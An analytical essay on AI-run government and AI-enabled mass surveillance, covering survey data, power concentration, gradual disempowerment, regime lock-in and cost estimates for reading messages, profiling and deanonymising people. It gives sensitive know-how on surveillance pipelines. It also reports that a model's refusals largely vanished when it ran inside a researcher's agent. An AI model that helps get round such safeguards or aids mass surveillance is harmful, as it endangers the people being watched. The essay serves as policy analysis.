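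| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,103 people in 69 countries | How they would most like community decisions handled | 3.7% want AI to decide for them, 8.4% want a person to decide for them, and 49.7% want to decide with AI explaining the issues |
| Rutgers | 5,154 US adults, July–August 2026 | Whether AI may make the final call, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority | Fewer than 10% would allow it for any of these |
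| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, March–April 2026 | How much they trust AI to "make ethical decisions" | 23% a great deal or a fair amount, 64% not much or not at all |
| Horton | More than 2,000 UK adults, 2025 | Whether AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector | 41% believe this |

The 3.7 per cent figure slightly overstates hostility to AI, because few people wanted a person to decide for them either. Among those willing to hand over the decision, about three in ten chose AI. But participants were mostly young, urban and online, with 67 per cent under 35, so they may be friendlier to AI than people worldwide. The Rutgers researchers also used an online sample, weighted to match the US population.

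People can think that AI would decide well and still not want it to decide. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that almost 40 per cent chose AI and about 31 per cent a person when asked who would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life. Yet in the ninth round, 70.6 per cent said AI should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even assuming it decides more accurately than people. One widely supported explanation was that people should make the decisions because they are the ones who live with the results, and better evidence of AI's competence would not answer that objection.

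Trust in AI also seems to depend on who controls it. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 55 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots but about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 per cent in late 2024 to 44 per cent in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 per cent. Republicans won the presidency between those surveys. The surveys don't show why confidence shifted, but some respondents may have been judging the people they expected to control the technology.

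## The case that AI-run government concentrates power

An AI government that refused every bribe could still concentrate power among very few people. In an 80,000 Hours article on extreme power concentration, Rose Hadshar argues that once AI systems run the economy, the government and the military, the goals their makers gave them will shape the future more than anything else. If only a few people choose those goals, everyone else could lose any real say in politics. Other critics are less concerned with who is in charge. They worry that the state will no longer need its citizens' work, that citizens will be unable to challenge its decisions, and that its rule may never end.

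### Aims, updates and hardware

Under AI rule, no court or council can overrule the system, but people still have to build and maintain it. Engineers choose the goals they train it to pursue, somebody installs later versions, and somebody owns the data centre where it runs. Any of these people could change how the country is governed without holding public office.

Hadshar, Davidson and Finnveden warn in their coup report of a president whose AI systems obey only him. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article describes a subtler case, involving an invented American company called Apex AI. Apex holds three of the nine seats on a council that oversees the country's AI projects, and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict economic collapse and defeat by China, and the proposal fails. Apex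 gets its way without anyone giving an unlawful order, because it controls what the decision-makers read.

Few organisations could build a rival system to check such advice. Hadshar cites an estimate that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost $480 million.

Anyone who can still retrain a ruling AI therefore holds final authority, which makes the AI a tool, but if nobody can retrain it, nobody can correct a mistake in its aims. A legislature could require several independent bodies to approve every update, much as the phone-mast search needs the keys of three agencies. That seems the best solution, but it would give people final authority, so it would no longer be AI rule. AI-run surveillance has the same weakness, since whoever updates the software can change what it looks for, but independent bodies can approve those updates while the AI still runs the surveillance.

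Rulers may also overestimate their own control. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI agents could break the law or undermine an authoritarian regime, because the state cannot deter them with punishment and they can only simulate loyalty to the party. Hadshar notes that people who want power may hesitate to use AI systems that could turn on them. That hesitation might protect a country from a cautious dictator, but it offers less protection from one who ignores the risk.

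### A state that does not need its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system trying to seize it. They think governments and economies now serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly without harming themselves. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important reason, and easy to miss because every society so far has had it.

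Taxes are the clearest example. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' work has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that states extended political rights and built schools partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work, the state would depend instead on the companies that ran them.

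Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a crackdown on protest made people work 10 per cent less. If 90 per cent of the government's revenue came from people's work, the crackdown would cost it 9 per cent of its revenue. If data centres provided most of the revenue and people's work only 10 per cent, the same crackdown would cost it 1 per cent.

Governments would have strong reasons to automate anyway. AI administrators would be cheaper than human ones, would not build their own power bases, and might give a state an advantage over its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect the results to look good at first, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Eventually the law might become too complicated for anyone to use without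 an AI system. In the most extreme version, the state comes to see human decisions as a source of error and removes them.

Power could become concentrated even if elections continue. In a scenario Hadshar described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, small groups within the parties use biased AI systems to choose candidates whom the technology companies like. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, and voters, who are getting richer, go along with it. A few oligarchs settle foreign policy and decide where to invest. She points out that workers today have a valuable asset that nobody can confiscate, their ability to work, whereas a government can cancel handouts.

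The closest existing comparison is with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them to argue that a government can ignore people whose money it doesn't need, but the evidence is mixed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that oil had not made countries more authoritarian over the long run, while Michael Ross argues that it has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. Norway was a settled democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is. Strong elections may therefore survive a change in the source of government revenue. But unlike even the richest oil state, a fully automated state would not need people to staff its ministries and police.

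A ruler's need for labour doesn't always help the labourers, either. Around 1900, King Leopold II of Belgium needed people in the Congo to collect rubber, and his agents took hostages and burned villages to make them do it. A ruler's dependence on people protects them when they can withhold their work. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, but governments still look after them because they vote. Votes alone seem to give people a good deal of protection, although pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs.

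Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the main actor and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it while they still have power. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by anticipating very advanced AI rather than by its arrival.

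Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argue that each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Jedlička seems right that there would be a fight, but he doesn't show that the public would win it. Much would depend on whether people organised while strikes were still effective.

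Gradual disempowerment requires widespread automation of the economy and the state, and it could happen under AI rule or under elected politicians who have come to depend on AI. The argument has little to do with surveillance itself, since a city that scans messages for bomb plots still needs its residents' taxes.

### A kind master

Even if an AI ruler looked after its citizens purely out of kindness, the philosopher Philip Pettit would call them unfree (Pettit 2024, *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*). He belongs to the republican tradition, which is named after the Roman republic rather than any modern party. It defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. Republicans call such subjection domination.

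The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains the idea with slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone. Republicans consider these slaves unfree because the master could start whipping them tomorrow. They find it absurd to define freedom as the absence of interference, since the slaves would then be largely free, and a slave who humoured his master into a better temper would become freer. In 1769 Joseph Priestley made the same point about Britain's lightly taxed American colonies, arguing that a power that could take one penny from them could take their last.

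It is also possible to interfere with someone without dominating them. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If she asks for it that evening and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. A state can likewise tax and police its citizens without dominating them if they share control of it equally.

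Under Pettit's "tough-luck test", people who lose out from a law should have reason to put it down to bad luck rather than to rulers who are hostile or indifferent to them. To have that reason, citizens need legal limits on officials' powers, ways to challenge decisions in the courts, the press and the streets, and elections for the main offices. Under AI rule, a man whose house the system planned to demolish could perhaps appeal to the system, but it would decide whether to take his appeal into account. Even if it always did, he would depend on its continuing to do so.

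AI-run surveillance under human rules can pass the test. A resident whose message the software wrongly flagged could sue, complain to a newspaper and vote against the council. She could do little of this if the council kept the rule secret and never told her about the flag, so Pettit's theory gives a strong reason to notify people afterwards.

One objection is that software cannot dominate anyone. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that rule by algorithms could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and are never hungry or in a bad mood. The argument fits Pettit's theory quite well, since he thinks only an agent can dominate. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions, or it may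 just transmit the will of its creators. Hamilton thinks advertising and social media algorithms already fail this condition, because users have almost no way to hold the companies to account.

The objection is most convincing for something like a fixed formula that calculates pensions. An AI ruler, by contrast, would have to pursue aims over many years and respond to people who obstructed it. Whether or not it had a will, citizens would have the same reason to try to please it as a slave has to please his master.

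Some philosophers also doubt that domination is a separate evil from the risk of interference. They would see nothing to fear from an AI ruler that was certain never to mistreat anyone. Republican theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the aim is to reduce the master's power rather than to improve the master's character. Critics also point out that parents' power over small children seems good for the children. But this comparison treats citizens like small children, and parents' power normally ends when their children grow up.

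### Decisions that nobody can follow

The legal scholar John Danaher describes a more ordinary loss of control in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. He explicitly does not mean that computers seize power, and an algocracy can have human officials at every level.

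Danaher argues that a government's decisions are legitimate only if people can understand them and participate in making them. Relying on algorithms reduces understanding and participation, so it threatens legitimacy even when the decisions are good. He adapts this from the philosopher David Estlund's argument about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Someone who cared only about results might have to hand power to a knowledgeable elite, and later to a program that knew even more.

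Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. The company's software puts each item wherever there is space, rather than keeping books with books, and records the location. This saves room and time, but workers cannot find anything unless the software plots their route. They know why the system exists but cannot follow what it does. Danaher fears that government could become like this. If software picks people for tax audits, he thinks they should be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, not just be told that it looks for likely tax evaders.

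This is difficult because, as with surveillance software, published rules are easier to evade and neural networks are hard to inspect. Companies also keep their programs as trade secrets, and new programs run on top of old ones that other teams wrote. Danaher argues that the programmers may not understand the whole system either, and that even if they were the real rulers, their rule would be no more legitimate.

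He doesn't conclude that governments should stop using algorithms. Tax offices are often short of staff, and software can find patterns of evasion they would miss. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automated screening could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, though programmers can build the same bias into the software. He would prefer to keep people involved, for example by having them review decisions, but doubts that any one such measure would be enough.

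In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) thinks this argument relies too heavily on opacity. In his view, secrecy makes a government illegitimate when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the government's obligations to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations, so critics of algocracy need a different argument. It is odd that a government could escape this criticism by replacing everyone who owed the public an explanation with algorithms. Pettit's account may provide the different argument critics need, because it depends on whether citizens can control the system rather than on whether the system has duties to them.

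Opacity is a problem for AI-run surveillance as well as AI rule. Searching for one phone that was near three banks is fairly easy to defend, because the question is simple and anyone can read how the method works. A neural network that flags "likely plots" for reasons nobody can explain is much harder to defend, even if a judge has approved its use.

### Governments that never end

Most bad governments have ended eventually, because their leaders died, their armies changed sides or another country defeated them. Lock-in means fixing a political order or set of values so that nobody can change it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that AI surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons could let a small group lock in its control of society. It added that locking in even today's values would be dangerous, because it would prevent further moral progress. Hadshar asks readers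 to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could help a regime stay in power. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries because people can copy a text exactly, though they could never copy the people who interpreted it. A regime with AI staff could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with copies. Advanced AI might also let governments make binding agreements that lasted even if every party came to regret them. A world government would also have no foreign rivals to overthrow it.

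Human opponents would have few ways to resist. Strikers can halt a factory or a railway because the owner needs their labor, so they would lose that bargaining power once machines did their jobs. Hadshar thinks people under such a regime might have even less power to overturn it than past groups without political rights had.

To last for many centuries, however, a regime has to deal with nearly every danger, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose that each year a regime has a 0.5 per cent chance of falling to each of four independent dangers: a succession crisis, a coup, an uprising and a foreign defeat. It then has an even chance of lasting about 35 years. If AI removes three of the dangers, that rises to about 138 years. An even chance of lasting 1,000 years requires a total risk below about 0.07 per cent a year.

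A model that faithfully applied a snapshot of its founder's wishes from 2030 would eventually have to deal with inventions and disputes that the founder never imagined. It might govern badly if it could not adapt, but adapting might slowly change its values. *Algorithmic A-Legality* adds that states without elections often rely on economic growth for their legitimacy, so they are at risk if they fail to deliver it. That risk would be smaller for a regime that no longer needed its people's cooperation.

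Surveillance alone cannot produce lock-in, though it can help by revealing opposition early. As long as people staff the police and voters can replace the government, they can also end the surveillance. Full lock-in requires machines to do the work of keeping the regime in power, whether the ruler is an AI or a human followed by his successors.

### Would secure rulers be gentler?

Hadshar also gives reasons why concentrated power might turn out well. A human ruler certain to keep power forever, or an AI ruler indifferent to losing it, would have less reason to censor newspapers or punish dissidents. AI could make a country so rich that its powerless citizens lived better than today's billionaires, if the ruler allowed it.

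She doesn't find this convincing, because a secure ruler could still act out of spite or fanaticism, and would have no reason to keep a promise to the public once it became inconvenient. Her example of unchecked rulers is the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979. But they were far from secure. They purged their own ranks of supposed traitors, fought a war with Vietnam and lost power to it in January 1979. Their crimes show what can happen when nobody restrains a government, but are weak evidence of how a completely secure one would behave. No ruler has ever been completely secure, so there is little evidence either way.

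A single dominant power might also make the world safer. It would have no equally powerful rival to fight in a great war. If it were the only AI developer, no competitor would push it to neglect safety, and if nobody else had dangerous AI, fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons.

Hadshar replies that regulation, international agreements and better safety techniques could reduce these dangers without a dictatorship. Getting to the peaceful end state could also be violent, because governments that believe one of them will soon rule the rest for good have reason to take enormous risks to avoid losing. She still thinks it is unclear whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks from AI overall. That seems fair, since having one ruler could prevent some wars, but the race to become that ruler could start others.

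### How AI could disperse power

New technology has sometimes weakened the powerful. Hadshar notes that the printing press helped shift power from the church towards city merchants. AI could also spread power if capable systems were cheap and widely available. A good AI lawyer would put a tenant on more equal terms with her landlord, and a small newspaper could compare ten years of government contracts with ministers' business interests in an afternoon.

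AI might also make more direct democracy practical. In 2015 a Taiwanese project called vTaiwan looked for rules on Uber that different groups could accept. It used Polis, software that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. More capable systems could summarise millions of written opinions and show where people agree. The public would need a way to check the summaries, because whoever controlled them could misreport what people wanted.

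How widely AI spreads depends partly on how it develops. If progress requires ever larger training runs, few companies will be able to afford them. Hadshar thinks more could compete if progress came instead from giving models more computing power to answer each question. Other companies could also catch up with the leader if AI did not speed up AI research, or did so only briefly. Commercial competition would then give the public steadily better models. Voters, journalists and politicians also have power to lose, and would probably defend it if they could see what was happening.

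The main difficulty is that wide access can still be very unequal. Hadshar says she would worry much less if AI made everyone more capable to a similar degree, but she expects the rich to gain far more because they can buy more computing power. A billionaire who wants a million human workers has to find, persuade and organise them, and some will refuse. With enough computers, he could run a million copies of an AI system instead. A charity that can afford ten copies would be better off than before, but further behind the billionaire.

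Whether AI concentrates or disperses power seems to depend mainly on these conditions:

| Condition | Power concentrates more easily if | Power disperses more easily if |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the best AI | One company or government has a long lead | Several rivals offer comparable systems, and the public can afford them |
| Income from automation | It goes mostly to the owners of AI and data centres | Citizens own a share, or have a claim that a government cannot easily cancel |
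| Control of the state's AI | One office can retrain or replace it | Changes need the consent of bodies that can refuse |
| Public information | Officials keep records secret, and one company's AI summarises the news | Residents can obtain records and check them with independent AI |

No single condition is enough to keep power dispersed. Giving everybody cheap AI would do little against an automated army that obeyed one person, and strict legal control of the army would not stop a few companies from buying political influence. For AI-run surveillance, control of the software and access to information matter most. AI rule conflicts with the dispersal of power more directly, because it gives one system final authority even if many people own shares in it.

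Some remedies also move power without dispersing it. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a chief executive to seize power but easier for an official to do so. Dividing control between them would probably be safer than giving it all to either, provided each could stop the other.

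## Whether AI makes surveillance cheap

East Germany had about 16.4 million people in 1989, and its secret police, the Stasi, employed 91,000 full-time officers. According to The Diplomat (2024), that was 0.6 per cent of the population, and the same share of China's population would be 8.4 million people. The Stasi also had about 189,000 informants that year, one for every 89 citizens, according to a glossary in the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the agency's records. In total, there was roughly one officer or informant for every 60 residents.

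Whether software could make surveillance much cheaper depends on which part of the work it does, though people on both sides of the argument about AI administrators tend to assume that it could. Somebody has to record a phone call (collection), work out what the speakers meant (analysis), find out whether an alarming remark was a plan or a joke (follow-up), and then warn, fine or arrest the speaker (coercion).

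### Collection

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that police had carried out a search under the Constitution when they attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy had been practical, because following somebody for weeks cost too much to do often. He gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated the cost of tracking one car day and night for 28 days, based on about $50 an hour for an FBI agent.

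| Method | Agents on duty throughout | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pursuit with five cars | 5 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper on the suspect's car, followed by one car | 2 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | 0 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest phone company | 0 | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper still required two agents to follow the signal by car for every hour of the 28 days, so it saved less than one might expect. The GPS device required only four hours of agents' work in total, to fit and later remove it, and cost about 1/770 as much as using the five cars. Phone tracking needed no agents in the field, so its cost depended mainly on the phone company's fees. For the 28 days, T-Mobile charged $2,800 and Sprint charged $30.

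Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts should treat a new technique as a search if it costs less than a tenth of the method it replaces. Their estimates leave out the cost of equipment and of having anyone review the data or act on it, so they show only that collection had become very cheap years before software could interpret a conversation.

Police don't always pay even these costs. Lipton (2026), in *“Free” Surveillance Tech Still Comes At A High And Dangerous Cost*, describes how vendors, federal agencies and wealthy donors have given local American police forces cameras, plate readers and other equipment in ways that bypass local oversight. People buy their own phones, and shopkeepers buy their own security cameras. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* points out that connecting those cameras can create a network covering most of a city.

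AI has contributed less to this stage than phones and cheap cameras have. It can recognise faces and transcribe speech, but its larger effect is probably indirect. A recording that nobody has time to play is hardly worth storing unless software can go through it.

### Reading everyone's messages

*The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier, 2023) uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired for surveillance reports where a man went, whom he met and what he bought, while one hired to spy on him plants a bug and reports what he said. Phones and payment cards had already made surveillance cheap enough to cover everybody, but spying stayed expensive because a person still had to listen to and understand the conversations. Governments could search messages for banned words, but people easily got round such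 filters.

Schneier expected language models to remove this limit because they summarise well. A government could ask for a list of everyone planning to attend a protest, or work out an organisation's structure by looking for people who pass on similar instructions. He admitted that the tools of 2023 missed important things and got others wrong, but said people do too.

Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) quotes a report that contractors to the US Department of Homeland Security advertise software that scans millions of posts and uses AI to summarise them. The department later confirmed that it was using digital tools to check visa and green card applicants' posts. Advertisements are weak evidence of how well the software works, but the price of reading posts on this scale is easy to estimate.

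Take a country with East Germany's population whose government can intercept every message, and suppose that each resident's messages come to 13,000 tokens a day. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so this is nearly 10,000 words. That is generous for written messages and leaves room for some transcribed calls. The total for a year is

13,000 tokens × 16.4 million people × 365 days ≈ 78 trillion tokens.

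At $0.10 per million tokens, roughly what the cheapest commercial models have cost, reading all this would cost about $7.8 million. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for a better model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, of $0.626 per million tokens of input and $5 per million tokens of output. At those prices, the reading would cost about $49 million, and writing a 100-token note on every resident every day would add $3 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and the strongest models of late 2026 may well cost more, but even at ten times the price the total would be about $520 million, or $32 per resident.

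Human readers could not do this at any realistic price. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 40 minutes to read one resident's messages from a single day. Covering the whole country would take nearly 1.4 million readers, or one resident in twelve, working eight hours a day with no days off. At the FBI's $50 an hour, reading one person's messages for 28 days would cost a little over $900, compared with about 24 cents for the software. The software is nearly 4,000 times cheaper, a much larger drop in cost than the one from five cars to a GPS device.

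These calculations leave out the cost of interception, storage and engineers, much as Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of equipment. They also assume that the government can read the messages, but it can't read encrypted ones unless it breaks into the phone or forces the company to help. Software can't capture what two people say on a walk without their phones, which an informant in 1989 could hear.

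### What software can infer

Reading text cheaply with software is useful only if the software interprets it correctly. Several studies from 2026 measured this accuracy on ordinary people's public writing, without access to private messages.

Current models can nearly always find facts that people have stated about themselves online. In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) tested a system on volunteers' own social media profiles. It extracted facts with an F1 score of 97.3 per cent, a measure that falls when software misses facts or gets them wrong. Its guesses about things the volunteers had never disclosed scored 4.73 out of 5. They describe the cost as negligible but present the system as help for security analysts rather than a replacement for them.

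Investigating a named person costs a little more. Chen and colleagues gave an AI agent the names and workplaces of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and had it search the web for other facts about them. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person for less than $3, and 93 per cent of them were correct. Human experts found about 15 facts per person, all correct, in an average of 18 minutes. The Gemini version took slightly longer, at 21 minutes. A version using OpenAI's GPT-4o took about five minutes and found 70 facts, but refused to investigate three in ten people.

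At 93 per cent accuracy, a file of 96 facts contains about seven false statements. Those errors may not matter to a swindler, but they could matter a great deal to someone whose file goes to the secret police. Computer scientists are also unusually easy subjects, because universities and journals publish accurate records of their careers. There would be far less about a retired bus driver on the open web, though a government could add its own tax, travel and medical records.

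The third task is to find out who is behind an anonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their real identities, then asked an AI agent to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

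The researchers also tried the task in the other direction, starting from a LinkedIn profile and looking for that person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The software found 45 per cent of the accounts when it was set cautiously enough that 99 per cent of its answers were right. An older statistical method found 0.1 per cent.

People who have written more are much easier to identify. In one test, the software had to match two halves of the same person's film discussions on Reddit. With 90 per cent of its answers correct, it found 48 per cent of people who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both halves, but only 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one. Lermen and colleagues warn that people who link their accounts to their real names are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide.

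Ordinary detective work is enough for all of this. A commenter on *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* remembers a student game in which he had to find a stranger. He used her Facebook page and a lecture timetable to work out where she was, and caught her within an hour. Practically anybody could have done it, but few people would spend an hour on each of a million strangers. Lermen and colleagues similarly conclude that language models threaten anonymity mainly because they cut the cost of work a skilled investigator could already do.

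Another commenter suggests having a model rewrite your posts in its own style. This might defeat software that recognises authors by their turns of phrase. One commenter says Claude Opus 4.7 can reliably recognise the journalist Kelsey Piper this way. Rewriting would help less against Lermen and colleagues' method, which relies mostly on what people reveal about their jobs, homes and interests.

A government that can order a phone company to name a subscriber may not need such a method. The method matters more for accounts on foreign services, and for governments whose courts would refuse the order. Companies that make AI models could also refuse to allow this use, as Anthropic did with mass domestic surveillance, but their safeguards are uneven. Gemini's own research tool refused all 30 of the requests that Chen and colleagues made, but the same model refused only about one in 30 when it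 ran inside the researchers' agent. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can block this use, because each step looks like harmless summarising, searching or ranking.

### 180,000 suspects

Suppose the government in the example is looking for people who organise strikes, and 0.1 per cent of residents do. Suppose also that its software flags 99 per cent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. That would be impressive accuracy for software that has to infer people's intentions.

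| | Residents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 16,400 | 16,236 |
| Everybody else | 16,383,600 | 163,836 |
| Total | 16,400,000 | 180,072 |

Only 9 per cent of the people it flags are organisers. In general, if *p* is the share of residents who are organisers, *d* the share of organisers flagged and *f* the share of everybody else flagged, then the share of flagged people who are organisers is

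*p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

When organisers are such a small share of the population (*p*), the false-alarm rate (*f*) matters far more than the detection rate (*d*). Catching the last 1 per cent of organisers would add 164 people to the list. Cutting false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would remove about 147,000 people from it, and half of those left would be organisers.

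The table also assumes that the software assesses each resident once a year. If it assessed everyone again each day with the same error rate, it would raise about 164,000 false alarms a day, many of them presumably about the same people.

Investigating 180,000 cases at 40 hours each would then keep about 4,000 officers busy for a year. The Stasi could have managed that easily, at two cases per officer. But The Diplomat estimates that China's domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents, and the same ratio of agents to population would give a country of 16.4 million fewer than 1,200. Each would have more than 150 cases, which is over three years' work. False alarms are therefore a serious obstacle for a government that hoped to save money by having a small secret police, but they matter little to one that already has a huge force.

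Police could avoid most false alarms by flagging only the people the software is surest about, but they would miss more of the people they were looking for. Lermen and colleagues measured this trade-off for their own task, matching Reddit profiles. When only one profile in 10,000 had a match to find, a cautious version of their software still found about 9 per cent of the matches, and nine in ten of the matches it reported were correct. A detector of strike organisers that did equally well would catch about 1,500 of the 16,400 and wrongly flag about 160 people. That might satisfy a ruler who wants to make an example of some organisers, though a government searching for bombers could not accept missing nine in ten.

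AI agents could also do part of the follow-up. Online investigations of all 180,000 people would cost about $540,000, at $3 per person. If the agents kept 90 per cent of the organisers on the list and cleared 95 per cent of the innocent, officers would have about 22,800 people left to investigate, an eighth of the original number, and 64 per cent of them would be organisers.

That result depends on the agents making different mistakes from the first program. Someone flagged for joking about a strike will probably look suspicious to a second model that reads the same joke. If the agents cleared only half of the innocent, 96,500 people would remain flagged, and 15 per cent of them would be organisers. New evidence, such as where people were on the night of a meeting, should help much more than having another model review the same material.

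Agents might also talk to suspects. Casoria and Romano distinguish passive collection from human operators contacting people online to learn what observation can't reveal. Their own system only predicted, better than chance, which of several personalised approaches a volunteer would prefer. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents researched people and sent them tailored phishing emails. Recipients clicked on these about as often as on emails by human experts. An AI informant that joins a strike committee's group chat and stays for months seems not far beyond these systems, though neither study built one.

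Other follow-up work is still physical. An AI agent can't look inside a garage or notice that a witness is frightened. It also can't determine what the government is looking for. Brookings notes that the visa checks search for "extremist" rhetoric and that it is unclear how officials would define the word. Without a definition, it is hard to say which answers are wrong, and an error rate of 1 per cent is meaningful only if somebody can.

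### Fines, codes and knocks on the door

Software can carry out some punishments by itself. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in China had to show a health code on their phones to board a train or enter many buildings. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the codes red for more than 1,300 bank customers whose deposits were frozen. Some of the customers had planned to protest. Officials didn't need police to enforce a red code unless somebody ignored it. Higher authorities later punished five officials for turning the codes red, because the codes were meant for controlling disease.

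Such penalties work only on people who need something the government can switch off. Forcing someone to stay at home or taking her to prison still requires people to do it, at least until the police have the kind of robots Tokson worries about.

The same pandemic shows that surveillance can still need a lot of labour alongside the software. In an interview with China Media Project, the political scientist Minxin Pei praised the phone tracking that Alibaba and Tencent helped to develop, but said that the lockdowns also relied on "grid management", in which local staff look after small blocks of a neighbourhood. He considered grid management much more labour-intensive.

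### China's informants

Pei, the most prominent sceptic about high-tech repression, argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance depends above all on labour and on the Communist Party's ability to organise it. WBUR (2024) puts the number of citizen informants in China's network at 16 million, or about one for every 88 people. That is almost exactly the Stasi's ratio in 1989, although China has far better technology than East Germany had.

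By contrast, China has far fewer secret police per person than East Germany did. Its 100,000 domestic security agents come to about one for every 14,000 people, compared with one Stasi officer for every 180. Pei's account suggests that this may be because people outside the secret police do much of the work the Stasi did, rather than because of technology. In China Leadership Monitor, he describes a system of "distributed surveillance", which spreads the work among many bodies. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Sentinel State* mentions the party's reach into businesses, universities and neighbourhood associations, and teams who knock on people's doors to intimidate them. China also has about 2 million ordinary police.

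According to China Leadership Monitor, surveillance technology has many blind spots, so local officials and informants have to do most of the routine work. This includes checking the whereabouts of "Key Individuals", a category that includes former soldiers, members of banned sects and people who repeatedly petition the government. Tracking software could miss a petitioner who leaves her phone at home, but a neighbour would be more likely to notice her going out.

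Pei's evidence is a good reason to doubt that cameras and location data can replace people, but it is much less relevant to language models. Cheung (2024), who interviewed Pei, names facial recognition and GPS tracking as the technologies Pei thinks matter less than human resources. Both mainly help collect information. Chatbots that could summarise a long conversation became widely available only in late 2022, so Pei's book, published in early 2024, must rest mostly on earlier research. In December 2023, Schneier was still describing mass spying as something about to happen.

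The number of informants may also be a poor measure of what technology can do. Many informants probably cost the government little, and some may hardly ever report anything. A ruler has little reason to dismiss cheap informants, even if software could replace most of them. A better test would be whether the police now rely on informants' reports less than they did in 2022, but nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know.

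Still, his points about following people and visiting them at home have dated much less than his points about understanding information, because a model that can read every message in a city can't physically go to someone's home.

### The cost at each stage

| Stage | What has made it cheaper | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Phones, GPS and cameras, mostly before language models | Hearing what nobody records |
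| Analysis | Language models, which cut the cost of reading by a factor of thousands | Deciding what counts as suspicious, and checking for mistakes |
| Follow-up | AI agents, for research that they can do online | Searches, interviews and most evidence from outside the records |
| Coercion | Automatic fines and blocked services, where people depend on them | Arrests, prisons and visits |

AI has clearly made analysis cheap. The evidence also supports large savings on the desk research involved in follow-up, but it comes from small tests on people who were easy to find. Savings across a whole population would depend heavily on the number of false alarms. There is little sign so far that AI lets governments use many fewer people for coercion.

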